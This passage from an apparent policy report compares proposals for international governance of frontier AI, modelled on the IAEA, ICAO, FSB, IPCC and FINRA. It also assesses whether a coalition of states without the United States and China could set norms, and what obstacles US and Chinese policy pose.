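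4. If the state has broken its agreement, the agency's 35-member board reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The board reported Iran in February 2006, for example, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in May 2023. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released and secured their models. Individual countries would still decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. Altman made the comparison with the IAEA again in New Delhi in February 2026.

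The authority OpenAI described would be more powerful than the IAEA. IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons, not whether its reactors are safe. The agency publishes safety standards, but they are mostly advisory, and it cannot order a state to close a reactor. The proposed authority could limit the release of a particular model, so it would be a full global regulator if the countries with frontier developers joined.

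The nuclear precedent is least helpful for the inspections an AI agency would mainly have to carry out, those of companies in the United States and China. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover only states without nuclear weapons. The position of the United States and China in AI is closer to that of the exempt states. Both countries could also veto any action by the Security Council. Trager and colleagues consider referral to the Council highly politicised and think AI needs faster responses.

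Supporters can reply that great powers have accepted inspection when it was mutual. Under their 1987 treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's bases. The five permanent members of the Security Council also share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from smaller groups that could threaten them, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. This is a reasonable argument that such inspections are possible, but the missile treaty came more than forty years after the first atomic bomb. The argument also leaves open whether anything about an AI model is as easy to check as a quantity of plutonium.

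### Certifying countries, like the aviation agency

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors examine whether a country has adequate aviation laws, licenses pilots and airlines properly, and can deal with safety problems. If they find a serious weakness, they can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO then offers help but has no power to punish the country.

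Other governments enforce the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which gives each country a commercial reason to comply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether countries meet the standards, and can restrict or ban flights by airlines from those that don't. When it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until September 2023. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

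Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. Each country's own regulators would regulate the companies.

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each country requires licences for frontier models above a computing threshold, for the companies that train them, and for large data centres. As examples, the authors suggest thresholds of 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre.
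3. The IAIO checks whether each country has adopted the standards and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

If a government let a developer release a powerful model without the required tests, the IAIO would withdraw the country's certificate. The developer would then lose its customers in certified countries, and so would other companies whose products relied on its model, even if they had done nothing wrong. All of these companies would have a reason to press their government to enforce the rules.

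Punishing a country usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Trager and colleagues want to make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Every certified country would then have the restrictions in its own law, so it would take effort not to enforce them. However, such an agreement would be harder to start, and one large market's departure could lead others to leave.

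The design also tries to protect commercial and national secrets. Each country's officials would inspect that country's companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see how a company trains its models. Small countries without technical staff could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. Its board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would need licences under their plan.

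Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed a similar but less definite "Advanced AI Governance Organization". It would set standards, help governments adopt them, and might also monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from reports by the governments themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to aviation-style audits or inspections of large data centres. More intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on. They also warned that international standards take a long time to write, while a frontier model can become outdated and widely available within a year.

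Aviation's safety record makes the ICAO model attractive. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers in 2019. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over that period, so ICAO is responsible for only part of the decline.

The weak point of the comparison with aviation is that airlines need to land in other countries, while people could go on using a banned AI model over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A country that refuses another's planes can usually find other airlines, and the refusal hurts the country that broke the rules, but a country that refused all American models might hurt itself more than the United States. The best reply is that frontier developers depend on large business customers,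 who are easier to regulate than individuals. A bank or hospital group is unlikely to build its services on a model it can't legally buy. Chips are also easier to control than software, because they are physical goods and few companies can make the most advanced ones.

The IAIO would set standards and verify compliance but leave enforcement to its members. It would therefore not be a global regulator by itself, but together with national regulators and trade restrictions it would do much of what a global regulator would do. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones and governments to agree on the structure within six months. They published the proposal about two months before the Bletchley summit, but neither that summit nor any later one adopted such a plan.

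### Reviewing each other's rules, like the Financial Stability Board

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, during the global financial crisis. It brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The United States and China are both members. The FSB is not based on a treaty, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations.

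The FSB coordinates the specialist bodies that write most of the detailed standards, such as the Basel Committee for banks. Members promise to put the standards into their own law and to accept peer reviews. In a review, officials from other members examine a country's rules, question its authorities and publish recommendations. Nobody can fine a country for ignoring them, but its government has to explain itself to other members it will keep dealing with.

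One example is the Financial Stability Board's work on banks that are too big to fail. Since 2011 the board has published a list of the banks whose collapse could endanger the world's financial system. In 2015 it agreed on a standard for how much capital and certain kinds of debt these banks must have, so that investors bear the losses if one fails. The standard had no legal force until national authorities adopted it.

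Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "global technology stability board". The name suggests that he has in mind the Financial Stability Board (FSB). He became its chair in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*. In early December 2026, the proposed board had no published design.

Carney's interest seems to come partly from a worry about relying on a few AI models. He said Anthropic's forced shutdown of two models in June showed the danger of this, and compared it to the systemic risks of 2008 (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). A board with this concern might list the models that banks and hospitals depend on most, much as the FSB lists important banks, and ask governments to make sure that users have a backup.

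The body's membership is also unclear. Carney had discussed a board "to regulate AI" with other leaders by late September, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The headline of The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) suggests a smaller group without China. But in November Carney raised AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He proposed monitoring methods and sharing lessons from AI incidents. He had met Xi Jinping the day before, but the Canadian account of their talks includes no mechanism or timetable for cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*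 (2026).

On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that something needed to be set up very quickly. He did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the global tech stability board was confirmed or still theoretical (CityNews, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

If Carney copies the FSB closely, the new body could agree on standards and embarrass governments that did not adopt them, but it would have no authority over companies. It would therefore not be a global regulator, even if people describe it as a board to regulate AI.

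A more basic problem, which Burnham's G20 plan shares, is that few governments have a regulator with power over frontier developers. Peer reviewers would have little to assess in a country with no AI law. But peer review can also push countries to build what they lack. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has no treaty either. It evaluates countries and publishes "black" and "grey" lists of those with weak controls, which can make foreign banks reluctant to deal with them. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% ten years earlier. They add that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure, so these figures are better evidence of changes in countries' rules than of the rules' effectiveness.

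The FSB has also taken up frontier AI itself. In an August letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). According to the Financial Stability Board, he asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority". But the FSB's mandate is financial stability, so it has little reason to deal with a model that helps someone make a virus.

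### Assessing evidence, like the climate panel

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess published research on climate change. It does no research of its own and makes no rules. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

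Such a body can still influence rules. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and governments used its findings when they negotiated the UN climate convention, which they adopted in 1992. Because of the report, the negotiators could decide what to do without first settling the science themselves.

Ho and colleagues proposed an equivalent, a "Commission on Frontier AI". Governments have since created two bodies that do much of this work, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel, but neither is a regulator. Yoshua Bengio, who helps lead both, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal. This model is the only one of the five that governments have already copied for AI, probably because it requires the least of them.

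Ho and colleagues expected two difficulties. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and there was no established discipline like climate science to protect the experts from political pressure. They suggested that a less formal advisory panel might keep up with the technology better than one that tried to represent every government. The *International AI Safety Report*, which no government can veto, is close to what they suggested.

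Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to their developers. Assessors can partly get around this by using outside researchers' tests and the reports that companies must file under new laws, and by pointing out which claims nobody outside the company has checked. But they can't describe an unreleased model that its developer has kept secret.

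### Sharing models and safety research

The other two bodies that Ho and colleagues proposed would not make rules either. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would give countries access to advanced AI that they could not afford to develop. One precedent is Gavi, the international vaccine partnership, which negotiates bulk purchases for poorer countries. The Collaborative could similarly buy access to models, or pay for versions in languages that companies neglect. Countries might have to accept safety rules in return, much as the IAEA combines technical help with inspection.

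This would appeal to the governments that put access first in the UN's Global Dialogue. But a general-purpose model is easier to turn into a weapon than a vaccine is, because the same model may be useful for both medicine and cyberattacks. The Collaborative could offer access through its own servers and keep the weights secret, which would reduce the danger but leave countries dependent on a system they don't control. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would help countries without the necessary electricity, training or local businesses.

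An "AI Safety Project" would bring researchers together to make advanced AI safer, and give them computing power and access to leading models. It would be patterned on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries share equipment that few could pay for alone. CERN owns its particle accelerators, but the safety researchers would need companies' permission to study their models. The project might also draw researchers away from those companies, where their work could have more effect. Ho and colleagues suggest working alongside industry, which would help with access but could leave the project dependent on the companies' goodwill. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

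### Letting the industry pay, like the American brokers' regulator

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit organisation that regulates stockbroking firms in the United States. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break them. The firms pay for it through fees. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and supervises its work. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

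Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. He wrote that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away". According to Constantin (2026), *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, AI companies would fund the US-led body, which would vet frontier models before release. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

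A body with the authority to coordinate a slowdown could make all the companies pause together, which would address the competitive pressure that weakened the promises they made in Seoul. It might also protect them legally, because a private agreement between competitors to delay their products could break competition law.

A regulator funded by the companies it oversees risks being controlled by them. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so none of them can easily dominate it. A body for frontier AI might depend on fewer than ten, including Hassabis's own employer, and they could design tests that suited their models and kept out newcomers. Hassabis's supporters can point to the SEC's oversight of FINRA. If fees were compulsory and a government agency had to approve the rules, a company could not threaten to withdraw its money when it disliked a decision. This safeguard would work only if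 the agency had enough technical staff to challenge the companies.

If backed by law, Hassabis's body would be an American regulator. It could reach most of the leading developers, but Chinese companies would have no obvious reason to join, and a slowdown without them would be hard to maintain. Because the United States would lead it, the American government might accept it more readily than a new international organisation, but other countries might see little difference between it and relying on the American government to protect them.

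### How the models compare

The table describes the original organisations. Its last two rows show the main AI proposal based on each one and whether the proposed body would be a global regulator.

| | IAEA | ICAO | FSB | IPCC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Some technical studies | Some technical studies | Monitors financial risks | Yes | No |
| Set standards | Yes, mostly advisory on safety | Yes | Yes, with specialist bodies | No | Yes, with SEC approval |
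| Verify | Inspects sites | Audits governments | Peer reviews | No | Examines firms |
| Enforce | Refers cases to the Security Council | Leaves it to states | Peer pressure | No | Fines, suspends and expels |
| Share benefits | Yes, nuclear technology | Yes, training and technical help | No | No | No |
| Membership | About 180 states | 193 states | Authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and international bodies | 195 states | American stockbroking firms |
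| Legal form | Treaty | Treaty | Charter, no treaty | Panel created by two UN bodies | Private non-profit under US law |
| Time to set up | Under four years from President Eisenhower's proposal | About a month to negotiate, over two years to take effect | Under three months from the G20's decision to the first meeting | Under two years | Just over a year from the law to its predecessor's registration |
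| Main AI proposal | OpenAI, 2023 | Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Carney, 2026 | Ho and colleagues' commission, 2023 | Hassabis, 2026 |
| A global regulator? | Yes, as OpenAI described it | Only together with its members' laws | Not if it follows the FSB | No | No, a national one |

The times in the table make the stronger organisations look quicker to build than they were. ICAO's founders negotiated its treaty in about a month in 1944, but its compulsory safety audits began only in 1999. The FAA had started assessing other countries' aviation authorities in 1992. The IAEA opened in 1957 but needed a second treaty before it could inspect all the nuclear material in most countries. The FSB started quickly because no parliament had to ratify anything and it replaced a smaller forum that had existed since 1999.

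FINRA's predecessor could discipline brokers almost from the start, because Congress had passed a law that allowed it to.

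## Can a coalition of like-minded states set norms for others?

A coalition that includes neither the United States nor China cannot legislate for most frontier developers the way Congress did for stockbrokers. It has to persuade outsiders to follow its norms, or put them at a disadvantage if they don't. The table compares the main AI texts that governments and companies have agreed to since 2019. A promise counts as precise if a third party could tell whether a signatory had kept it.

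| Instrument | Signatories | Precision | Checking | Known follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | About 40 members and other adherents | Low, apart from an exact definition of AI | None on compliance | Legislators copied the definition |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | UNESCO's member states | Mostly low | Governments report on themselves | Hard to trace |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 and EU; 69 countries and the EU in the Friends Group | Medium: eleven actions, no thresholds | Published questionnaire, unverified | About 44 organisations have filed reports |
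| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Low | None | A yearly scientific report |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Medium | None | National institutes test some models |
| Seoul government texts, 2024 | 10 and 27 countries, each with the EU | Low to medium | None | A network of institutes, but no shared thresholds |
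| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | High: a framework, thresholds and a deadline | Outsiders can see who has published | 12 frameworks a month after the deadline |
| General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | UN members, by consensus | Low | None | Hard to trace |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN members | High on two new bodies, low on the rest of AI | A review in 2027 | Both bodies exist |
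| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 countries and the EU | Medium, and binding | Reports by governments, once in force | One ratification |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Low | None | A few voluntary projects |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Very low | None | Too early to tell |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | At least 11 companies | Low | None | Too early to tell |
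| September call, 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | Low, though it asks for a lot | None | Too early to tell |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Medium | A promised public repository | Too early to tell |

### Does precision fall as membership grows?

Promises have generally been vaguer when more parties signed them, with the most exact coming from twenty companies and the vaguest from ninety countries. The signatories of the Paris statement agreed on AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted by ThePrint, but set no test for any of these seven qualities. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the Paris summit, which France modelled on the UN's climate conferences, with the earlier, smaller and tightly focused meetings.

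The Global Digital Compact is an exception to the pattern. Nearly every government promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, and within a year both existed on paper. The promise was easy to keep because the UN had to carry it out and no member had to change its laws. The Paris Call is an exception in the other direction. Only nine countries backed it, yet its clause on independent evaluation has three qualifications in the copy published by the Government of the Netherlands.

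The number of signatories seems to matter less than how much the most reluctant of them would give up by agreeing to the text. India probably left frontier risk out of its declaration to win US support. Guatemala, which also signed, is unlikely to have objected to a sentence about losing control of AI.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that an agreement can be both precise and universal. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, agreeing to halve their use of certain chemicals by 1999 and to stop buying them from countries that stayed out. Every UN member has since ratified it. However, the United States, home to the largest producer of those chemicals, was among the countries pushing for the treaty, whereas it opposes such an agreement on AI.

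Few of the texts have had much measurable effect. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council warned before the New Delhi summit that many initiatives fail when they have to turn a lofty consensus into real commitments.

### Imitation

A norm can spread because governments copy each other, as the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). At first, a few committed people try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. Once about a third of states have done so, many others follow quickly, largely because they care about their reputation and want to belong. Eventually people take the norm for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote.

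Finnemore and Sikkink use the ban on anti-personnel landmines as their example of a tipping point. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined by that December. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France, which both made mines, may well have been critical in this sense, unlike a country that neither made nor used them.

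Jonas Gahr Støre is a good example of the kind of persuader they had in mind. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that he recruited Canada to the September call by text message. Mark Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

A third of the UN's members would be about 64 countries. The September call has far fewer supporters, but the Hiroshima code, which the United States helped write, has 69 countries in its Friends Group. Even so, Meta and xAI have never filed a report. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote mostly about things governments do themselves, such as laying mines or holding elections. When companies have to do the work, the number of governments that support a norm is a much weaker sign that it has taken hold.

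Imitation has worked best where copying took little effort, as with the OECD's definition, or where lawmakers could build on what companies already did, as California did after Seoul. It has worked less well for promises that are hard to keep. As competition increased, four of the leading developers weakened the promise to stop, which shows that developers had not come to take it for granted.

### Market access

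Companies sometimes apply the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", because that market is often the EU. Apple, for example, moved new iPhones to the USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU requirement.

Whether this works for AI depends on the rule. A company that has to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon will normally do it once, and users everywhere benefit. The same goes for protecting the model's weights against theft. But a company can easily add a warning label for European users alone, or keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its new models there because of uncertainty about EU rules.

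The test of this mechanism has only just begun. The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies had already told the OECD that EU law influenced how they govern AI, so the law may have affected some of them before the Commission could fine them. The law has much less influence over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

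### Pressure on outsiders: the money-laundering task force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is probably the best example of a small group that changed the laws of nearly every other country. The G7 created it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), it had 16 founding members: the G7 countries, the European Commission, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. They agreed on 40 recommendations within a year and began to monitor one another in 1991.

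In 2000 the task force began to name outsiders too. Its first blacklist had 15 countries and territories, none of them a member. The current system has a milder "grey" list as well, and it works roughly like this:

1. Evaluators from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work.
2. If the weaknesses are serious, the country goes on the grey list and commits to an action plan with deadlines.
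3. National authorities pass the news to their banks. On 30 October 2026, for instance, an office of the US Treasury told American financial institutions to consider the latest lists when reviewing their policies, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.
4. Banks become more careful with customers in the country, or leave. Local businesses and politicians then press their government to comply, according to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university.
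5. Inspectors visit to confirm the reforms, and the country comes off the list.

Algeria and Namibia completed the process in June 2026, while Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined the grey list, according to FATF (2026). Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off the grey list in October. Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the blacklist. FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but it asks them only to check dealings with Myanmar more carefully.

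The task force's recommendations are soft law, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, most through nine regional bodies. China and Russia were not original members, but both later joined and held the presidency. China joined in 2007, and a Chinese official was president in 2019–20. Russia's membership is now suspended.

The system's fairness is disputed. Most of the 200 jurisdictions have no vote of their own and take part through a regional body, and critics complain that the lists fall mainly on poorer countries. The United States has never been on the grey list, although evaluators found in 2016 that it did far too little to reveal who really owns its companies. But the task force has grey-listed several of its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. It has also started to let a few non-members attend in their own right, and Jamaica and Nigeria did so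 in June.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that being listed reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Innocent people are also harmed when banks refuse whole groups of customers, and charities have struggled to send money to places in crisis. In June the task force changed one of its standards so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid.

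The club was far better at getting countries to pass laws than at stopping money laundering. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the authorities intercept about 0.1% of criminal proceeds, and that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover. Nobody can measure criminal money well, and the rules may deter some crimes that never show up in such figures, but the contrast would hold even if Pol were off by a factor of ten. An AI coalition could likewise mistake the number of safety frameworks for evidence that models are safe.

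An AI version of the list might name developers that refuse independent testing, and regulators could tell banks and hospitals to consider this before buying from them. That could work against a company whose rivals had passed the tests, but it would be much harder to use against all the leading American developers together. The task force's founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Switzerland, so outsiders needed the founders' banks more than the founders needed the outsiders. With frontier AI, most of the coalition's members need the American developers more than those developers need them.

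### A binding text: the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The United States helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, so it is a good test of whether a binding text does better than a voluntary one.

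The duties are general and include no capability threshold or test for a frontier model. Governments must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. If a welfare office uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, for example, the government must make sure that the office documents the system, tells applicants enough to let them challenge a decision, and gives them somewhere to complain. Governments must also consider whether some uses call for a ban, but each decides for itself.

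The convention also has large gaps. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence at all, nor most research on systems that are not yet available for use, which would include many of the most capable models at any given time.

Each government can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the principles directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will use its own AI Act. EU companies therefore gain few if any new duties. A government could join without copying any of the Act, although Ursula von der Leyen celebrated the signing by declaring that the Act "goes global",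 according to Eunews.

By October 2026 the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories: the EU, 15 European or Caucasian countries, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced at a meeting in Moldova. The European Parliament had earlier given its consent by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the EU is not a member, at least four more parties must ratify, including three that are.

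It is too early to call the convention a failure. The Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime had the same rule and took more than two and a half years to come into force, but it now has around 80 parties, including the United States. The AI convention does suggest, however, that a binding text isn't necessarily precise. Negotiators kept it broad enough for countries with very different laws to sign, and the Seoul commitments are much more demanding for frontier developers, even though they aren't binding.

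### What the present coalition could use as leverage

The coalition's largest asset is its customers. The combined economies of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia are roughly as large as America's, and frontier developers need foreign sales to pay for their data centres. These governments could require independent tests for any model sold to a bank, a hospital or a ministry. But Britain has no such law, and the countries that signed the two calls have not agreed to act together.

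Some of them also control equipment that chipmakers cannot replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A German company supplies their optics, and Japanese companies dominate the market for the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use with them. The Netherlands signed both calls, Germany signed the September one, and Japan signed the Paris one. In theory, these three countries could refuse to supply factories whose chips go to developers that reject safety tests.

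In practice this threat is hard to believe. ASML's machines depend on American components, which gives the US government a say in where they are sold. The factories that use them are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and also make chips for phones and cars. China already cannot buy the most advanced machines, so the coalition cannot threaten to cut it off from them. A Dutch government that carried out the threat over a test would also risk harming the country's most valuable company, and perhaps its relations with its main military ally.

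Testing skill is a gentler form of leverage. Britain's AI Security Institute knows how to test frontier models, which few governments do, and companies may prefer one respected test to many poorly designed ones. If many countries accepted its results, a developer that passed could sell in all of them without further checks. Poorer countries would also have a reason to join. In the September call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders said they wanted stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and shared testing is one way to do that. But the institute needs developers' cooperation to see a model before release, which limits what it can demand of them.

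The companies' signatures on the Paris Call may be more useful than they look. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Most governments have no such standards for frontier models, but Canada or Japan could write some, and a signatory that ignored them would break a specific promise. This would put no pressure on Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer, because none of them signed.

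Finally, the coalition could try to build its own frontier model. Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several institutions proposed this in 2025 for "mid-sized economies". They warned that countries without their own models or computing hardware would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). With a good alternative supplier, the coalition could more credibly threaten to refuse American models. But building a frontier model would be very expensive and would add another competitor to a race the coalition wants to slow down.

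### Is that enough?

Those who think a coalition can set norms for others can point out that the money-laundering task force also began with 16 members and no treaty. Developers want foreign customers and a good reputation, and several signed the Paris Call although their own government did not. The coalition can influence American rules without federal action by giving state legislators good texts to copy. The federal position could also change, since the United States signed the Council of Europe convention under one president and rejected global governance under the next. Even the present administration accepts common rules on some subjects. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7's leaders agreed at Evian to move from separate national rules on children's online safety towards a harmonised framework.

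The first objection is that the coalition lacks the United States and China. They are the critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because the norm is about what their companies build. Leaders and aides told Zeff and colleagues that the United States was reluctant to address the risks of a technology behind so much of its growth. American companies must also obey their own government first, as Anthropic did in June when it shut down two models worldwide.

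The coalition also has less time than the task force had. The task force published its first blacklist eleven years after it began, and took even longer to reach most of the world. Money laundering changed during those years, but much more slowly than frontier models do.

The case that a coalition can set norms for others seems stronger for models that companies sell abroad. If its members require independent tests and incident reports by law as a condition of sale, most developers will probably comply, and some will do so worldwide because it is simpler. The case is much weaker for models that companies use only internally. European regulators can keep an untested model out of hospitals in Berlin or Madrid, but they have no sale to block if the developer uses it only to build its successor in a Texas data centre.

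## Obstacles to a single global regulator

A regulator backed by the United States and China could regulate a data centre in Texas, which a coalition of other countries cannot. Neither government has agreed to one. Even if both did, someone would have to check what companies do on their own computers, respond when a great power broke the rules, and keep the rules up to date.

### American policy

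The US government opposes even bodies much weaker than a global regulator. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 it pressed G20 commerce ministers, meeting in North Carolina, to take a hands-off approach to AI and avoid new rules. It also planned to ask them not to establish any new oversight bodies, according to a White House official cited in Stan (2026), *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Michael Kratsios, who in New Delhi had rejected global governance, promoted "Carolina Principles" instead. TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範*, citing Reuters, notes that American aims largely match those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American.

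The administration's main reason is competition. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports President Trump saying that beating China matters most in the AI race. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But a rule that slowed every developer equally would leave the leader in front. The more reasonable fear is that American companies would obey such a rule while Chinese ones cheated, so American consent depends partly on whether anyone can check compliance.

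The administration does accept some oversight at home. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The companies promised internal controls, audits and board supervision (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

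The US government can use the accord to argue that an international body is unnecessary. But a future regulator could also build on the work of outside auditors with access to six leading American companies, especially if Congress made the audits compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Curi (2026) describes divisions within the administration in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, so its position on AI may be less settled than Kratsios's speeches suggest.

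### Chinese policy

China has supported an international institution for AI, at least on paper, since October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China backed talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI and called for testing that varies with the level of risk. China also demanded respect for national sovereignty and equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. The last point is aimed at American controls on chip exports, so China's idea of global governance includes ending one of Washington's main policies.

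China has since created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The other founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

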